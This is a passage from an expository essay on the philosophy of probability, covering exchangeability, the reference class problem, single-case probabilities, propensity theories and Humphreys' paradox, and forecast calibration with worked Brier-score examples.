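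An Allan variance that keeps falling in proportion to $1/\tau$ as the block length $\tau$ grows indicates that longer averaging still helps. A flat stretch suggests slow wandering, and a rising one suggests drift. The method needs a long record, because the longest blocks give very few pairs to compare. If a person's same-side bias faded evenly by 1.5 percentage points over 10,000 flips, the best block length would be about 4,800 flips, and the record would contain only two such blocks. Having so few blocks may partly explain why the three people who flipped the most in the coin study showed three different patterns.

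### Exchangeable trials

Shuffling a record of trials doesn't change the overall fraction of each result, but it destroys any evidence of drift. We can therefore ignore the order only if it carries no information. De Finetti made this idea exact. A person regards a series as *exchangeable* if they give the same probability to every ordering of the same results, such as HHT, HTH and THH.

Exchangeable trials need not be independent. Suppose an urn contains one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The probability of black, black, white is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$. The orders black, white, black and white, black, black each have probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac24$, also $\tfrac1{12}$. Each draw changes the chances for the next, but the order of the results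 does not affect their probability.

*De Finetti's theorem*, from the 1930s, concerns endless series of this kind. If a person regards an endless series of yes-or-no trials as exchangeable, their probabilities are the same as if the series had one unknown probability $p$, with the trials independent once $p$ is given. For any particular sequence of $n$ trials with $k$ successes,

$$P = \int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dF(p),$$

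where $F$ describes how plausible each value of $p$ is. For the urn, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and the integral for two blacks and one white is again $\tfrac1{12}$. The variance of $p$ is then also $\tfrac1{12}$, so $\rho$ is $\tfrac13$. An endless series of draws from one such urn therefore tells no more about the average over all such urns than three draws from three separate urns.

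The series has to be endless, or at least possible to extend indefinitely. If someone draws the original two balls without replacing them, black–white and white–black are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But the two balls never match, whereas two trials that shared an unknown $p$ would match with a probability of at least one half.

De Finetti used the theorem to explain why people speak of a coin's unknown probability. On his view, they only need to judge that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, and the unknown $p$ is a convenient way of expressing that judgement. A frequentist can accept the theorem and interpret $p$ as the limiting frequency, since the theorem implies that the fraction of heads converges to $p$ with probability 1. The limit also stays the same, with probability 1, under any computable place selection, as in von Mises's collective. But exchangeability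 is a statement about the probabilities of sequences, so defining probability this way is again open to the charge of circularity.

Exchangeability is the right condition to examine when deciding whether to assume that trials share a common probability. It requires less than independence with a known probability, and people can test it by looking for drift or patterns in the order of the results. Passing these tests supports the assumption but cannot establish it for future trials.

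In the coin study, one person's flips are not exchangeable with everyone else's, because knowing who made a flip helps predict its outcome. De Finetti also dealt with cases like this, in which trials are exchangeable only within groups. Here each person's flips form a group with its own $p$. If the people are exchangeable with one another too, their values of $p$ behave like draws from a common distribution, which is the assumption behind the variance floor. A person's $p$ may also change with practice, so that their hundredth and ten-thousandth flips have different probabilities. Counting only recent flips may then predict the next one better, even though using fewer flips increases the sampling error.

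## Which class of trials an event belongs to

Someone predicting a person's next coin flip could use the same-side frequency among all the flips in the coin study, among that person's flips, or among that person's last thousand. These frequencies will usually differ, and the same problem arises for almost any event outside a casino.

Suppose that 62 per cent of 50-year-old men live to 80, as do 72 per cent of those who have never smoked and 55 per cent of those who are roofers. A 50-year-old roofer who has never smoked belongs to all three classes. Each figure is correct for its class, so they don't contradict each other, but they give three different answers for his own chance of living to 80. Classes based on his town, his parents' ages or the day of the week he was born could give more. Deciding which class to use is called the *reference class problem*.

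### From Venn to Reichenbach

Venn illustrated the problem with the example of John Smith, a man who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer do. Statistical statements like these can all be true of their classes and still lead us to expect different things of one man. Venn pointed out that this conflict doesn't arise in ordinary logic. If nobody with this cancer lives five years, then John Smith won't, even if some men live to 50.

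Venn advised choosing a class whose members resemble John Smith in as many ways as possible, as long as the class is large enough to give a stable average. Each added detail makes the members more like him but leaves fewer of them. Venn would therefore drop details until "we no longer gain more in quantity than we lose in quality". Insurers of his day did something similar when they sorted trades into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous instead of setting a rate for each trade.

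Reichenbach later made this a rule, saying that we should use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Fetzer, 1977, *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*). If a person belongs to two overlapping classes, the right class is the overlap. For example, the right class for a 21-year-old with tuberculosis is 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. We can ignore any property that doesn't change the frequency, such as the person's initials.

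Reichenbach considered a statement about a single case to be shorthand for a statement about a class, useful because people have to act. He called the number his rule gave for the patient a *weight*, and did not think it was the patient's own probability. Unlike the death rate among 21-year-olds, the weight depends on what people know, so a doctor who reads a new survey may change it although nothing about the patient has changed.

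### When two classes conflict

The rule fails when a person belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and nobody has statistics for the overlap. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten consumptives, as people with tuberculosis were then called. John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, is wondering whether to go.

Both figures can be true whatever happens to English consumptives. Suppose 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives go to Madeira, and 100 people belong to both groups. All 100 could benefit, if the other 900 English people suffer and 800 of the other 900 consumptives benefit. All 100 could also suffer, if 800 of the other 900 English people suffer and the other 900 consumptives all benefit. In both cases, nine in ten English people suffer and nine in ten consumptives benefit, so the two figures don't limit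 how many of the 100 benefit.

Most people would trust the figure for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. Venn agreed, but noted that this reasoning relies on knowledge that the two figures don't contain.

An insurer could use either figure and still balance its books if the mix of customers stayed the same. Venn saw that the mix would change, because consumptive English customers would learn to describe themselves as consumptives to get the cheaper rate. The remaining English group would then have a higher death rate than before, so publishing a frequency can change the class it describes.

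According to Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Reichenbach thought that the only remedy in such cases was to gather data on the overlap. Thorn thinks we can often do better. Suppose that Robert lives in a south-facing flat, and 60 per cent of the people in such flats own cars. He also lives on the third floor, where 40 per cent do. Thorn forms every pair of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps only the pairs in which both own cars or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two frequencies, the fraction of the remaining pairs who own cars is

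$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)} = \frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.24} = 0.5.$$

That is a sensible answer here, but the formula can go badly wrong. If 20 per cent of each group own cars, it gives Robert a probability of about 6 per cent. But if 20 per cent of the whole building own cars too, neither fact about Robert affects the probability, and the natural answer is 20 per cent. The formula misses this because it leaves out the overall frequency of car ownership. It agrees with ordinary probability theory when half of all residents own cars and, among owners and non-owners alike, the direction a flat faces is unrelated to its floor.

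### How narrow is too narrow

Even when one class lies inside another, Reichenbach's rule depends on what counts as "reliable". Suppose a surgeon is about to operate on a patient with a rare blood disorder. Of 10,000 earlier patients, 20 per cent had a complication after the operation. Of the 25 among them who had the disorder, 10 had the complication, or 40 per cent. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points for the broad class and about 10 points for the narrow one.

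The broad figure of 20 per cent is precise but may not be the right one for this patient. Its *bias* is the difference between the frequencies in the broad and narrow classes. The narrow figure has no such bias, but it is noisy because it comes from only 25 patients. If the narrow class's true frequency were 25 per cent, the broad figure would be off by five points and the narrow one typically by nearly nine. If it were 40 per cent, the broad figure would be off by 20 points and the narrow one typically by about 10. The two have about the same typical error when the true frequency is 29 per cent. With 2,500 patients in the narrow class, they would have the same typical error at just under 21 per cent.

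The surgeon does not know the true frequency. If it were 20 per cent, 10 or more complications in 25 patients would occur only about 1.7 per cent of the time, which suggests that the disorder matters. But someone who had looked through 60 such groups of patients, all with a true frequency of 20 per cent, would expect to find about one with this many complications.

*Partial pooling* is a compromise that takes a weighted average of the two figures. Let $\sigma_n$ be the standard error of the narrow figure, and let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the true frequencies among narrow classes of this kind. The narrow figure gets the weight

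$$w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_n^2},$$

and the broad figure gets the rest. With $\sigma_n$ at 10 points, the estimate depends on how much narrow classes usually differ:

| Spread between narrow classes ($\sigma_b$) | Weight on the narrow figure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.04 | 21% |
| 5 points | 0.20 | 24% |
| 10 points | 0.50 | 30% |
| 20 points | 0.80 | 36% |

When the spread is 10 points, either figure alone is typically off by about 10 points over many such classes, and their average is off by about 7.

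The surgeon has to estimate the spread from other narrow classes. She can compare complication rates across many rare disorders and subtract the variance expected from sampling error, as one would with results from different laboratories. This assumes the disorders are exchangeable, meaning there is no prior reason to expect a higher rate for one than for another. If doctors already know that this disorder stops blood from clotting, that assumption is false, and pooling pulls the estimate towards the rate for patients who are not like this one.

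The formula also works best when the true frequencies roughly follow a bell curve. In the coin study, the average person's same-side probability was 0.510, with a standard deviation of 0.0156 between people. One person had a same-side fraction of 0.601 in 2,800 flips, and partial pooling estimates this person's probability at 0.577. But 0.601 is nearly six standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen with a bell curve, so 0.577 is probably too low.

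Pooling estimates the frequency in a class that someone has already chosen. The surgeon could have grouped the patients by age or by hospital.

### Narrowing without end

Reichenbach expected the frequency to approach a limit as the class narrows, so that after some point further details hardly change it. On the standard view of quantum physics, for example, knowing a radium atom's age or where it came from does not change the probability that it will decay in the next century. Fetzer calls a class homogeneous when every smaller class that contains the case has the same frequency. Von Mises similarly required that no place selection change the limiting frequency in a collective.

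But most events do not belong to a class that anyone knows to be homogeneous. Fetzer's example is his own car, a red 1970 Audi that failed to start on a misty morning in March 1976, half an hour after he had drunk a cup of coffee. If enough such details define the class, it contains only one trial, and the frequency of failure in it is 1. Damp in the distributor may have mattered and his flannel overshirt presumably did not, but a single trial cannot show which details made a difference. The difficulty remains even with larger classes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that homogeneity must hold for every possible way of dividing the data, so nobody can find or verify a homogeneous class with finite data.

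In *On Individual Risk* (2018), the statistician Philip Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. Each new fact about Sam shrinks the group of people who match him, until only Sam is left. "Deep" risk is Dawid's term for the value at which one hopes the frequency of death in the group will settle as facts are added. He sees no clear reason why the frequency should settle before only Sam is left, and little evidence that it does.

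### Whether there is one true probability

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates two questions. The metaphysical question is whether the roofer has one true probability of living to 80. Hájek thinks a probability is always the probability of one thing given another, just as a train's speed is always relative to something, such as the ground. He treats conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks usually define the probability of $A$ given $B$ from two unconditional probabilities, as $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$. On this view, the roofer's 62, 72 and 55 per cent are all correct, and no further figure is his one true probability.

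In practice, the roofer needs to know which of these figures he should use when he decides how much to save for his old age. Hájek calls this question epistemological and concedes that treating all probabilities as conditional does not answer it.

He also argues that frequentists are not alone in having the problem:

- **Classical interpretation:** The probability depends on how one lists the possible cases. In Dawid's example, two coins can land with no heads, one head or two heads, which makes the probability of two heads 1/3 if the three cases are equally possible. Listing the coins separately gives four cases and a probability of 1/4.
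- **Logical interpretation:** Probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence one chooses to count.
- **Propensity:** A tendency belongs to a physical set-up, and somebody has to say what the set-up includes. The roofer's body, his job and the safety of his ladders could all be part of it.
- **Degrees of belief:** Someone who says that beliefs should match known frequencies must say which frequencies.

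Some versions of these accounts avoid the problem, such as the view that every event has its own propensity, or the view that any degrees of belief are acceptable as long as they obey the probability axioms. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they do not explain why probability should be a guide to life.

Not everyone accepts this. *The propensity theory* (2007), published in the same issue of *Synthese*, proposes using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causes to solve the problem for propensities. Fetzer also preferred propensities, because they let us distinguish properties that help to cause an outcome from properties that merely go along with it. This is an advantage because it excludes initials and overshirts, however well they match the statistics. But a man's lifespan has so many causes that a list of all of them may still describe only him.

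People who think of probabilities as degrees of belief have a better reply, that a person should use everything they know and so doesn't need to choose a class. But the roofer would still have to judge how much his job matters compared with not smoking, and he would need data on classes of people to do that. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that changing one's interpretation of probability doesn't help, and that the hard part is deciding which objective facts should constrain one's beliefs. Hájek's argument therefore weakens one common reason for abandoning frequentism, but it doesn't affect his other objections.

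### Starting from groups or from individuals

Dawid sorts accounts of probability by whether they apply first to groups or to individuals, and calls them "groupist" and "individualist". People often move between the two without noticing. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent because she carried a faulty gene. Dawid traces the number to a testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with such mutations. Jolie took this figure for a group as her own risk.

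Applying a group's rate to an individual requires some reason to treat the individual as a typical member. A frequentist needs the members to be alike in every relevant way, while someone who treats probability as a degree of belief needs only exchangeability, which is easier to satisfy. Students differ in ability, but a person who doesn't know which are more able can treat their exam results as exchangeable and use the overall failure rate for any of them. Once that person learns that one student, Karl, is particularly bright, the overall rate no longer applies to him, though it still applies to the group.

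Sometimes an event belongs to several suitable classes of trials. Suppose Karl has failed 10 per cent of his exams, and 40 per cent of students fail Statistics. Someone who can't tell the exams apart can use 10 per cent as Karl's risk of failing Statistics, and someone who can't tell the students apart can use 40 per cent. Someone with all the results should use both figures, by comparing Karl with other students and Statistics with other exams. Dawid says that a general method exists in principle, but it relies on advanced mathematics and is hard to apply.

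Calculating an "individual margin of error" is a mistaken way to move from groups to individuals. The psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke did this in 2007 to criticise the tests that courts use to predict violence. They considered a card game that the player wins 75 per cent of the time. For 100 deals, the Wilson interval runs from 66 to 82 per cent, and for a single deal they calculated 12 to 99 per cent. Dawid objects that the player's success rate in one deal can only be 0 or 100 per cent, so such an interval describes nothing. The 75 per cent comes from the make-up of the pack, so playing only once doesn't make it uncertain.

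Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting from probabilities for individual cases. He assumes that a forecaster uses a fixed body of information, such as the past weather, to give a probability for every case, such as rain on each day. For any set of days that could be chosen in advance with that information, for example Tuesdays that follow two wet days, the average forecast should in the long run match the fraction of those days on which it rains. This is a strict form of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, and the choice of days works much like a place selection.

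If two forecasters use the same information and both meet this requirement, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero as the days go on. For example, suppose forecasters know only which of nine risk categories a standard test puts each released prisoner in. A forecaster must then give every prisoner the reoffending rate for that prisoner's category, so the information determines the class and the forecaster doesn't have to choose one.

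However, this does not give any one person a definite risk. The requirement applies only in the limit, so a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still satisfy it. No method can guarantee forecasts that satisfy it whatever happens. The requirement also depends on the order in which the cases are listed, and the right forecasts would be different with more information. On the days when the first forecaster gave a 40 per cent chance of rain, the forecasts of better-informed forecasters would vary from day to day but average 40 per cent.

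Dawid concludes that every account of individual risk is unsatisfactory to some degree. He would keep the term, but asks anyone who uses it to explain what they mean. If he had to assess a prisoner called Cain for parole, he would consider everything he knew about Cain and similar people, and give the odds at which he would bet on Cain committing a violent act. Others could then check his forecasts for many prisoners against what happened, but could not check his forecast for Cain against an "objective" risk, which Dawid thinks does not exist.

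Dawid adds that ignoring some of what one knows may be wise, because forecasts based on a few simple facts are easier to get right on average than forecasts based on detailed ones. This is the same trade-off between bias and noise as in the surgeon example. For parole decisions, he suggests that a law could list the facts to use, and a prisoner could appeal if the list left out something important.

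### Naming the experiment

A frequentist can reply that the question was incomplete. Vervoort defines probability only for a stated experiment, so a question that doesn't specify one has no answer. Van Fraassen's earlier definition, which Vervoort quotes with approval, similarly refers to a "suitably designed experiment" performed under "suitable conditions".

The frequency definition works well when somebody has specified the conditions of the trial. An insurer that sells policies to 50-year-old men who have never smoked, and checks each application in the same way, is running something like a repeatable experiment. The frequency of survival to 80 among its customers is a fact about that procedure, and it does not conflict with a different frequency among roofers. If the insurer adds a question about occupation, it may predict claims better, but it will be running a different experiment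 with different probabilities.

In Cain's case, the experiment isn't specified until the parole board or a law determines which facts to consider. Two boards with different rules could both report correct frequencies yet disagree about whether to release him. The reply explains how both frequencies can be correct but gives no reason to prefer one set of rules.

A patient who asks a surgeon "what are my chances?" has not described an experiment either. Vervoort recommends the word "likelihood" for everyday questions about what a particular person will do, and would keep "probability" for quantities that obey the mathematical theory. This usage is consistent, but it does not help the patient decide on the operation. The surgeon can specify an experiment by giving the chances for patients over 60 at this hospital, and a colleague can give them for patients with this blood disorder. Both answers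 may be right for their classes, but the patient still has to choose which one to act on.

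## Events that happen only once

Suppose the patient and the surgeon agree on a reference class, and 20 per cent of earlier patients in it had complications. The patient will still have the operation only once, so the frequency of complications in that trial will be 0 or 1. But the patient wants to act on a number in between. This is the *problem of the single case*, probably the best-known objection to frequentism.

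A *single-case probability* is a probability that someone assigns to one particular event rather than to a class or series of events. Doctors assign them to patients, pollsters to elections and physicists to atoms. A finite frequentist who counts only the event itself can give it only a probability of 0 or 1, depending on whether it happened. On this view, if the world contained only one atom of some radioactive element, its probability of decaying at the exact moment it did would be 1, whatever the physics of its decay.

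### Unrepeated and unrepeatable events

Someone who tosses a coin once and then melts it down could have tossed it again, so a hypothetical frequentist can still ask how further tosses would have landed. A radium atom also decays only once, but physicists treat all atoms of the same radium isotope as exactly alike, so they can count decays across many atoms.

The frequency definition is harder to apply to elections. Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the 2020 American presidential election unrepeatable in a strong sense, along with the American Civil War and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. A second vote a week later would not be another trial of the same experiment, because the voters would know the first result. One can group the election with earlier ones, but the frequency then depends on which elections one considers similar.

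His most extreme case is the universe. Some cosmologists think that quantum fluctuations could have influenced whether it became open or closed, a difference in how space curves on the largest scale. If so, the outcome was a matter of chance, but with only one universe we can't count how often each outcome occurs.

### Refusing to answer

Von Mises held that the probability of a single event has no meaning. He wrote that we can say nothing about one person's probability of death, even if we know their health in detail. He also declined to apply his theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth.

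His better reason for denying that single events have probabilities was that a probability, as he defined it, belongs to a series, just as population density belongs to a region and not to any of its inhabitants. He also cited the reference class problem, but that only makes "Mr Smith's probability of dying this year" ambiguous, and naming a class would remove the ambiguity.

Von Mises's view that a single event has no probability is less restrictive than it seems. A doctor can still tell a patient that 20 in 100 similar patients had complications, and adding "so your own probability is 0.2" reports no further observation. But the patient has to decide whether to have the operation, and von Mises gave no rule for basing that decision on the frequency among other patients. Some critics therefore think he ignored the problem instead of solving it.

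### Wagering on the class frequency

Reichenbach's *Philosophical Foundations of Probability* treats probability as a relation between a condition and an outcome. "The probability of a six is 1/6" leaves out the condition "if someone throws the die", which listeners supply. A probability for one patient similarly leaves out the class of patients it is based on. To act on it, we make what Reichenbach called a *posit*. We do this by treating a statement as true without knowing that it is, much as a gambler backs a horse, and the class frequency measures how good the bet is.

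The policy works well over many cases. If 80 per cent of similar operations succeed, someone who always posits success will be right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who instead posits success in a randomly chosen 80 per cent of cases and failure in the rest will be right only $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68$ per cent of the time.

However, a patient who has one operation makes only one bet. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce considered this problem in 1878 and concluded that to reason logically about chances, people must care about the whole community and not only about their own fate. A less demanding answer is to count all the posits that one person makes in a lifetime. These can concern different kinds of events, because Poisson's law of large numbers allows the probabilities to differ. Someone who makes 1,000 independent posits with an average weight of 0.75 can expect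 about 750 to be right. This is a good reason to follow the policy with umbrellas and train connections, but a poor one if a single bet matters more than all the others together, as an operation might.

The weight also cannot be tested. If the operation fails, the posit that it would succeed was false, but a weight of 0.8 is compatible with failure. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008) accept the criticism that Reichenbach's posits make unfalsifiable predictions, but they defend a second kind of posit in his work, which they show can agree with Bayesian reasoning in certain circumstances.

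### Tendencies of a set-up

Propensity theorists say that a single trial can have a probability because the probability is a tendency that exists before the outcome. Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", similar to a person's habit. Popper assigned the tendency to the whole set-up, including the way someone throws the die. He wanted to make sense of statements in quantum physics such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1,600 years is 1/2".

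Philosophers have since developed two kinds of theory. In long-run theories, including Popper's first, repeatable conditions tend to produce certain frequencies. A fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. In single-case theories, such as Ronald Giere's, the die has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three on a particular throw.

Donald Gillies argues for a long-run propensity theory in *Varieties of propensity* (2000). His version requires only approximate agreement between probability and frequency in long, finite series, so people can test it by counting outcomes. But it doesn't assign a probability to a single throw in itself, or to an election whose conditions nobody can repeat. Popper's early version relies on limiting frequencies, and some critics think it reduces to von Mises's theory.

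Single-case theories answer the objection by assigning a probability to the individual event. On the morning of an election, for example, the whole situation might have a tendency of 0.7 to make one candidate win. Gillies objects that such claims are untestable and "metaphysical rather than scientific". Whoever wins, the result is compatible with a tendency of 0.7 and with one of 0.3. Physicists can test a claim about one radium atom by counting decays in others if all the atoms have the same tendency, which they have good theoretical reasons to believe. Nobody has comparable reasons to believe that different elections have the same tendency.

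Giere compares propensities with electric charge, which physicists also know through its effects. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock replies that experiments revealed general properties of charge, such as that like charges repel, but it is hard to think of an experiment that could show that propensities are never negative or that they add up to 1.

### Humphreys' paradox

There is also reason to doubt that propensities obey the rules of probability. Paul Humphreys published the argument in 1985. In one of his examples, a source emits photons one at a time. Each has a 0.5 chance of hitting a half-silvered mirror, and a photon that hits the mirror has a 0.5 chance of passing through it. A photon that misses cannot pass through, so each emitted photon has a 0.25 chance of passing through.

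Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the probability that a photon hit the mirror, given that it passed through:

$$P(\text{hit} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{P(\text{passed} \mid \text{hit})\,P(\text{hit})}{P(\text{passed})} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.25} = 1.$$

Every photon that passed through must have hit the mirror, so the frequency of hitting the mirror among those photons is 1. But if the probability is a tendency to produce an outcome, it should be 0.5, because the photon had a tendency of 0.5 to hit the mirror when it left the source, and nothing that happened at the mirror afterwards could change that. Similarly, a positive test has no tendency to have come from a sick patient, even though a sick patient may have a tendency to test positive.

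Some philosophers concluded that propensities are not probabilities, and Fetzer and Donald Nute devised a separate calculus for them. The blog post *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* argues, less drastically, that each set-up has its own probability function, which obeys the usual rules. The source and the mirror together form one set-up. In its function, the conditional probability of 1 is a ratio of two probabilities, not a measure of a tendency that runs backwards in time. Suárez, in *The Chances of Propensities*, similarly argues that the set-up should be an index on the probability function, not a condition inside it.

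This solution has a price. Some conditional probabilities then measure no tendency, so propensity cannot be the meaning of every probability.

David Lewis proposed an account of single-case chances that doesn't rely on tendencies. He thought the laws of nature are the true summary of the world's history that best combines simplicity, information and, for laws that involve chance, fit with what happened. The chances are whatever those laws imply. The only atom of a rare element could then get its decay probability from a general law that also covers common elements. The theory is close to frequentism, because the chances still depend on what happens. Like frequentism, it has trouble with whether the universe is open or closed, because that single outcome seems compatible with any chance.

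### Probability as degree of belief

De Finetti defined probability as a property of the person judging an event, not of the event itself. Your probability is the price at which you would be willing to either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If that price is 0.70 for a bet on a candidate's victory, your probability of that victory is 0.7. This definition doesn't require a reference class or repeated trials.

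The prices still have to be consistent with one another. Suppose you price a bet on candidate A at 0.40, one on candidate B at 0.35, and one on "A or B" at 0.65, where each winning bet pays 1. Someone can sell you the two separate bets for 0.75 and buy the combined one from you for 0.65. Whoever wins, the payouts cancel, and you lose 0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against a person whose prices obey the rules of probability.

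Bets are an imperfect way to measure how probable someone thinks an event is. A large bet on sleeping well tonight may keep you awake. Hájek mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999. He stood to win a million pounds, but he could not have used the money if he had won.

A more serious objection is that a person can obey every rule and still have absurd beliefs. Someone who gives a candidate far behind in every poll a probability of 0.99, and all the rivals together 0.01, is consistent. Hájek says that this view lacks a standard for judging degrees of belief, as truth is the standard for ordinary beliefs.

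The physicist Appleby argues in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing* that frequentists cannot avoid single-case probabilities. His example is a series that begins with many tosses of a coin and continues forever with throws of a die, where a one counts as heads and anything else as tails. Even if half the coin tosses land heads, nobody would expect half the throws of the die to count as heads. We would expect half heads if the coin tosses continued, because we assume that the probability of heads stays the same on every toss. That assumption requires each individual toss to have a probability.

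Von Mises's axioms do not remove the difficulty. Because there are only finitely many coin tosses, they change neither the limiting frequency nor the effect of any place selection, so the mixed series is still a collective. A frequentist can reply that the experimental conditions must stay the same, rather than the probability, and that each toss does have conditions. This reply is reasonable, but it does not explain how to tell which changes in the conditions matter.

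Appleby also argues that every use of a probability is a bet on a single case. A frequentist who predicts that the fraction of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will lie between 0.48 and 0.52 is predicting the result of one run, much as someone might predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose. Such predictions apply the strong form of Cournot's principle, which covers only probabilities close to 0 or 1. A frequentist can therefore accept the principle and still deny that a probability of 0.2 describes one patient.

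Appleby admits that the alternative also has a drawback. Suppose a machine is meant to display a random 20-digit number, but faulty machines display only numbers that begin with ten zeros. You press the button once and get ten zeros followed by ten other digits. That number is $10^{10}$ times as probable from a faulty machine as from a sound one. If one machine in 1,000 is faulty, yours is almost certainly faulty, but if only one in $10^{20}$ is, yours is almost certainly sound. If you don't know how many are faulty, you have to guess, and Appleby sees no way to single out one starting assumption as correct.

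Frank Ramsey, who developed the degree-of-belief view before de Finetti, suggested judging the habit that produces a belief rather than the belief about a single case. If someone has the habit of inferring that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, he wrote, the best degree of belief to have is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

### Checking forecasts together

Frequencies can also be used to judge forecasts of single events. One forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain cannot be right or wrong in any simple sense, but a hundred such forecasts can be checked by seeing whether it rained on about 60 of the 100 days. The match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur is called *calibration*.

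Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Anna forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day. Ben forecasts 60 per cent on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He forecasts 10 per cent on the other 60, and it rains on 6 of them. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, even though they give different probabilities every day.

The *Brier score* measures how close the forecasts come to the outcomes. If $p_i$ is the forecast for day $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, the score over $N$ days is

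$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Anna's score is $(30 \times 0.7^2 + 70 \times 0.3^2)/100 = 0.21$. Ben's is

$$\frac{24 \times 0.4^2 + 16 \times 0.6^2 + 6 \times 0.9^2 + 54 \times 0.1^2}{100} = 0.15.$$

Suppose we group the days by forecast. Group $k$ has $n_k$ days with the forecast $p_k$, and it rains on a fraction $f_k$ of them. The score then splits into two parts:

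$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - f_k)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k f_k(1-f_k).$$

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration. The second part is small when the forecaster has separated the wet days from the dry ones. Two more forecasters, Cara and Dev, show how the parts work. Cara sorts the days exactly as Ben does but exaggerates, giving 90 per cent and 0 per cent. Dev always knows what will happen.

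| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration penalty | Uncertainty left | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% on 40 days, 10% on 60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Cara | 90% on 40 days, 0% on 60 | 0.042 | 0.15 | 0.192 |
| Dev | 100% on 30 days, 0% on 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cara's forecasts are worse than Ben's but better than Anna's, even though Anna's are calibrated and Cara's are not. Calibration alone is therefore a weak test, since anyone who knows the overall frequency of rain can pass it.

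The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is $q$ but announces $p$ expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$.

On a particular day, Anna may say 30 per cent, Ben 60 per cent and Dev 100 per cent. All three are perfectly calibrated, so we cannot tell from the frequencies which number is the probability of rain on that day. The frequencies do show that Ben is a better forecaster than Anna over the whole record, but Anna's forecast was closer to the outcome on 22 of the 100 days: the 16 dry days when Ben said 60 per cent and the 6 wet days when he said 10 per cent. Dawid's result that forecasters with the same information must eventually agree doesn't apply here, because Ben evidently knows things that Anna doesn't.

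A frequentist can accept all this, because each forecast picks out its own class of days.

This way of grouping events also helps with events that happen only once. A forecaster can give a 60 per cent chance to one outcome in each of an election, a football match and a court ruling, and we can count how many of these forecasts come true even though the events have nothing else in common.

This check needs many forecasts, though. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 60 per cent on 40 independent occasions will usually see between 18 and 30 of the events occur. Ben's 24 rainy days in 40 would also have been unsurprising if he had said 50 or 70 per cent. With 400 forecasts, the margin shrinks to about five percentage points either side of 60 per cent. Someone who forecasts only American presidential elections would need 160 years to make 40 forecasts.

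Forecasting all 50 states separately does not provide 50 independent trials, because a polling error tends to affect many states at once. If the intraclass correlation of the forecast errors were 0.2, the 50 states would provide about as much evidence as five independent contests.

Weather forecasters have the advantage of making many forecasts and learning the results quickly. A 1963 study by Sanders found that even inexperienced forecasters could be well calibrated, except when their forecasts were close to 0 or 100 per cent.

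### Probabilities as predictions from a model

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives an account of probability centred on calibration. Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a *prediction method*, which first reduces a situation to a few features, such as temperature and air pressure, and then applies a rule or model to turn them into a number.

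For Höltgen, even the probabilities that seem most objective depend on the method used to assign them. A player who throws an eight-sided die in a casino considers only the die's symmetry, ignores details such as the croupier's name and the surface of the table, and gives each face a probability of 1/8. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the wheel's symmetry allows, and used it in casinos. On Höltgen's view, the usual roulette probabilities therefore come from a method that leaves out how the ball and the wheel are moving, and are not properties of the wheel.

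A set of predictions is calibrated, in Höltgen's sense, if they add up to the number of events that occur:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i.$$

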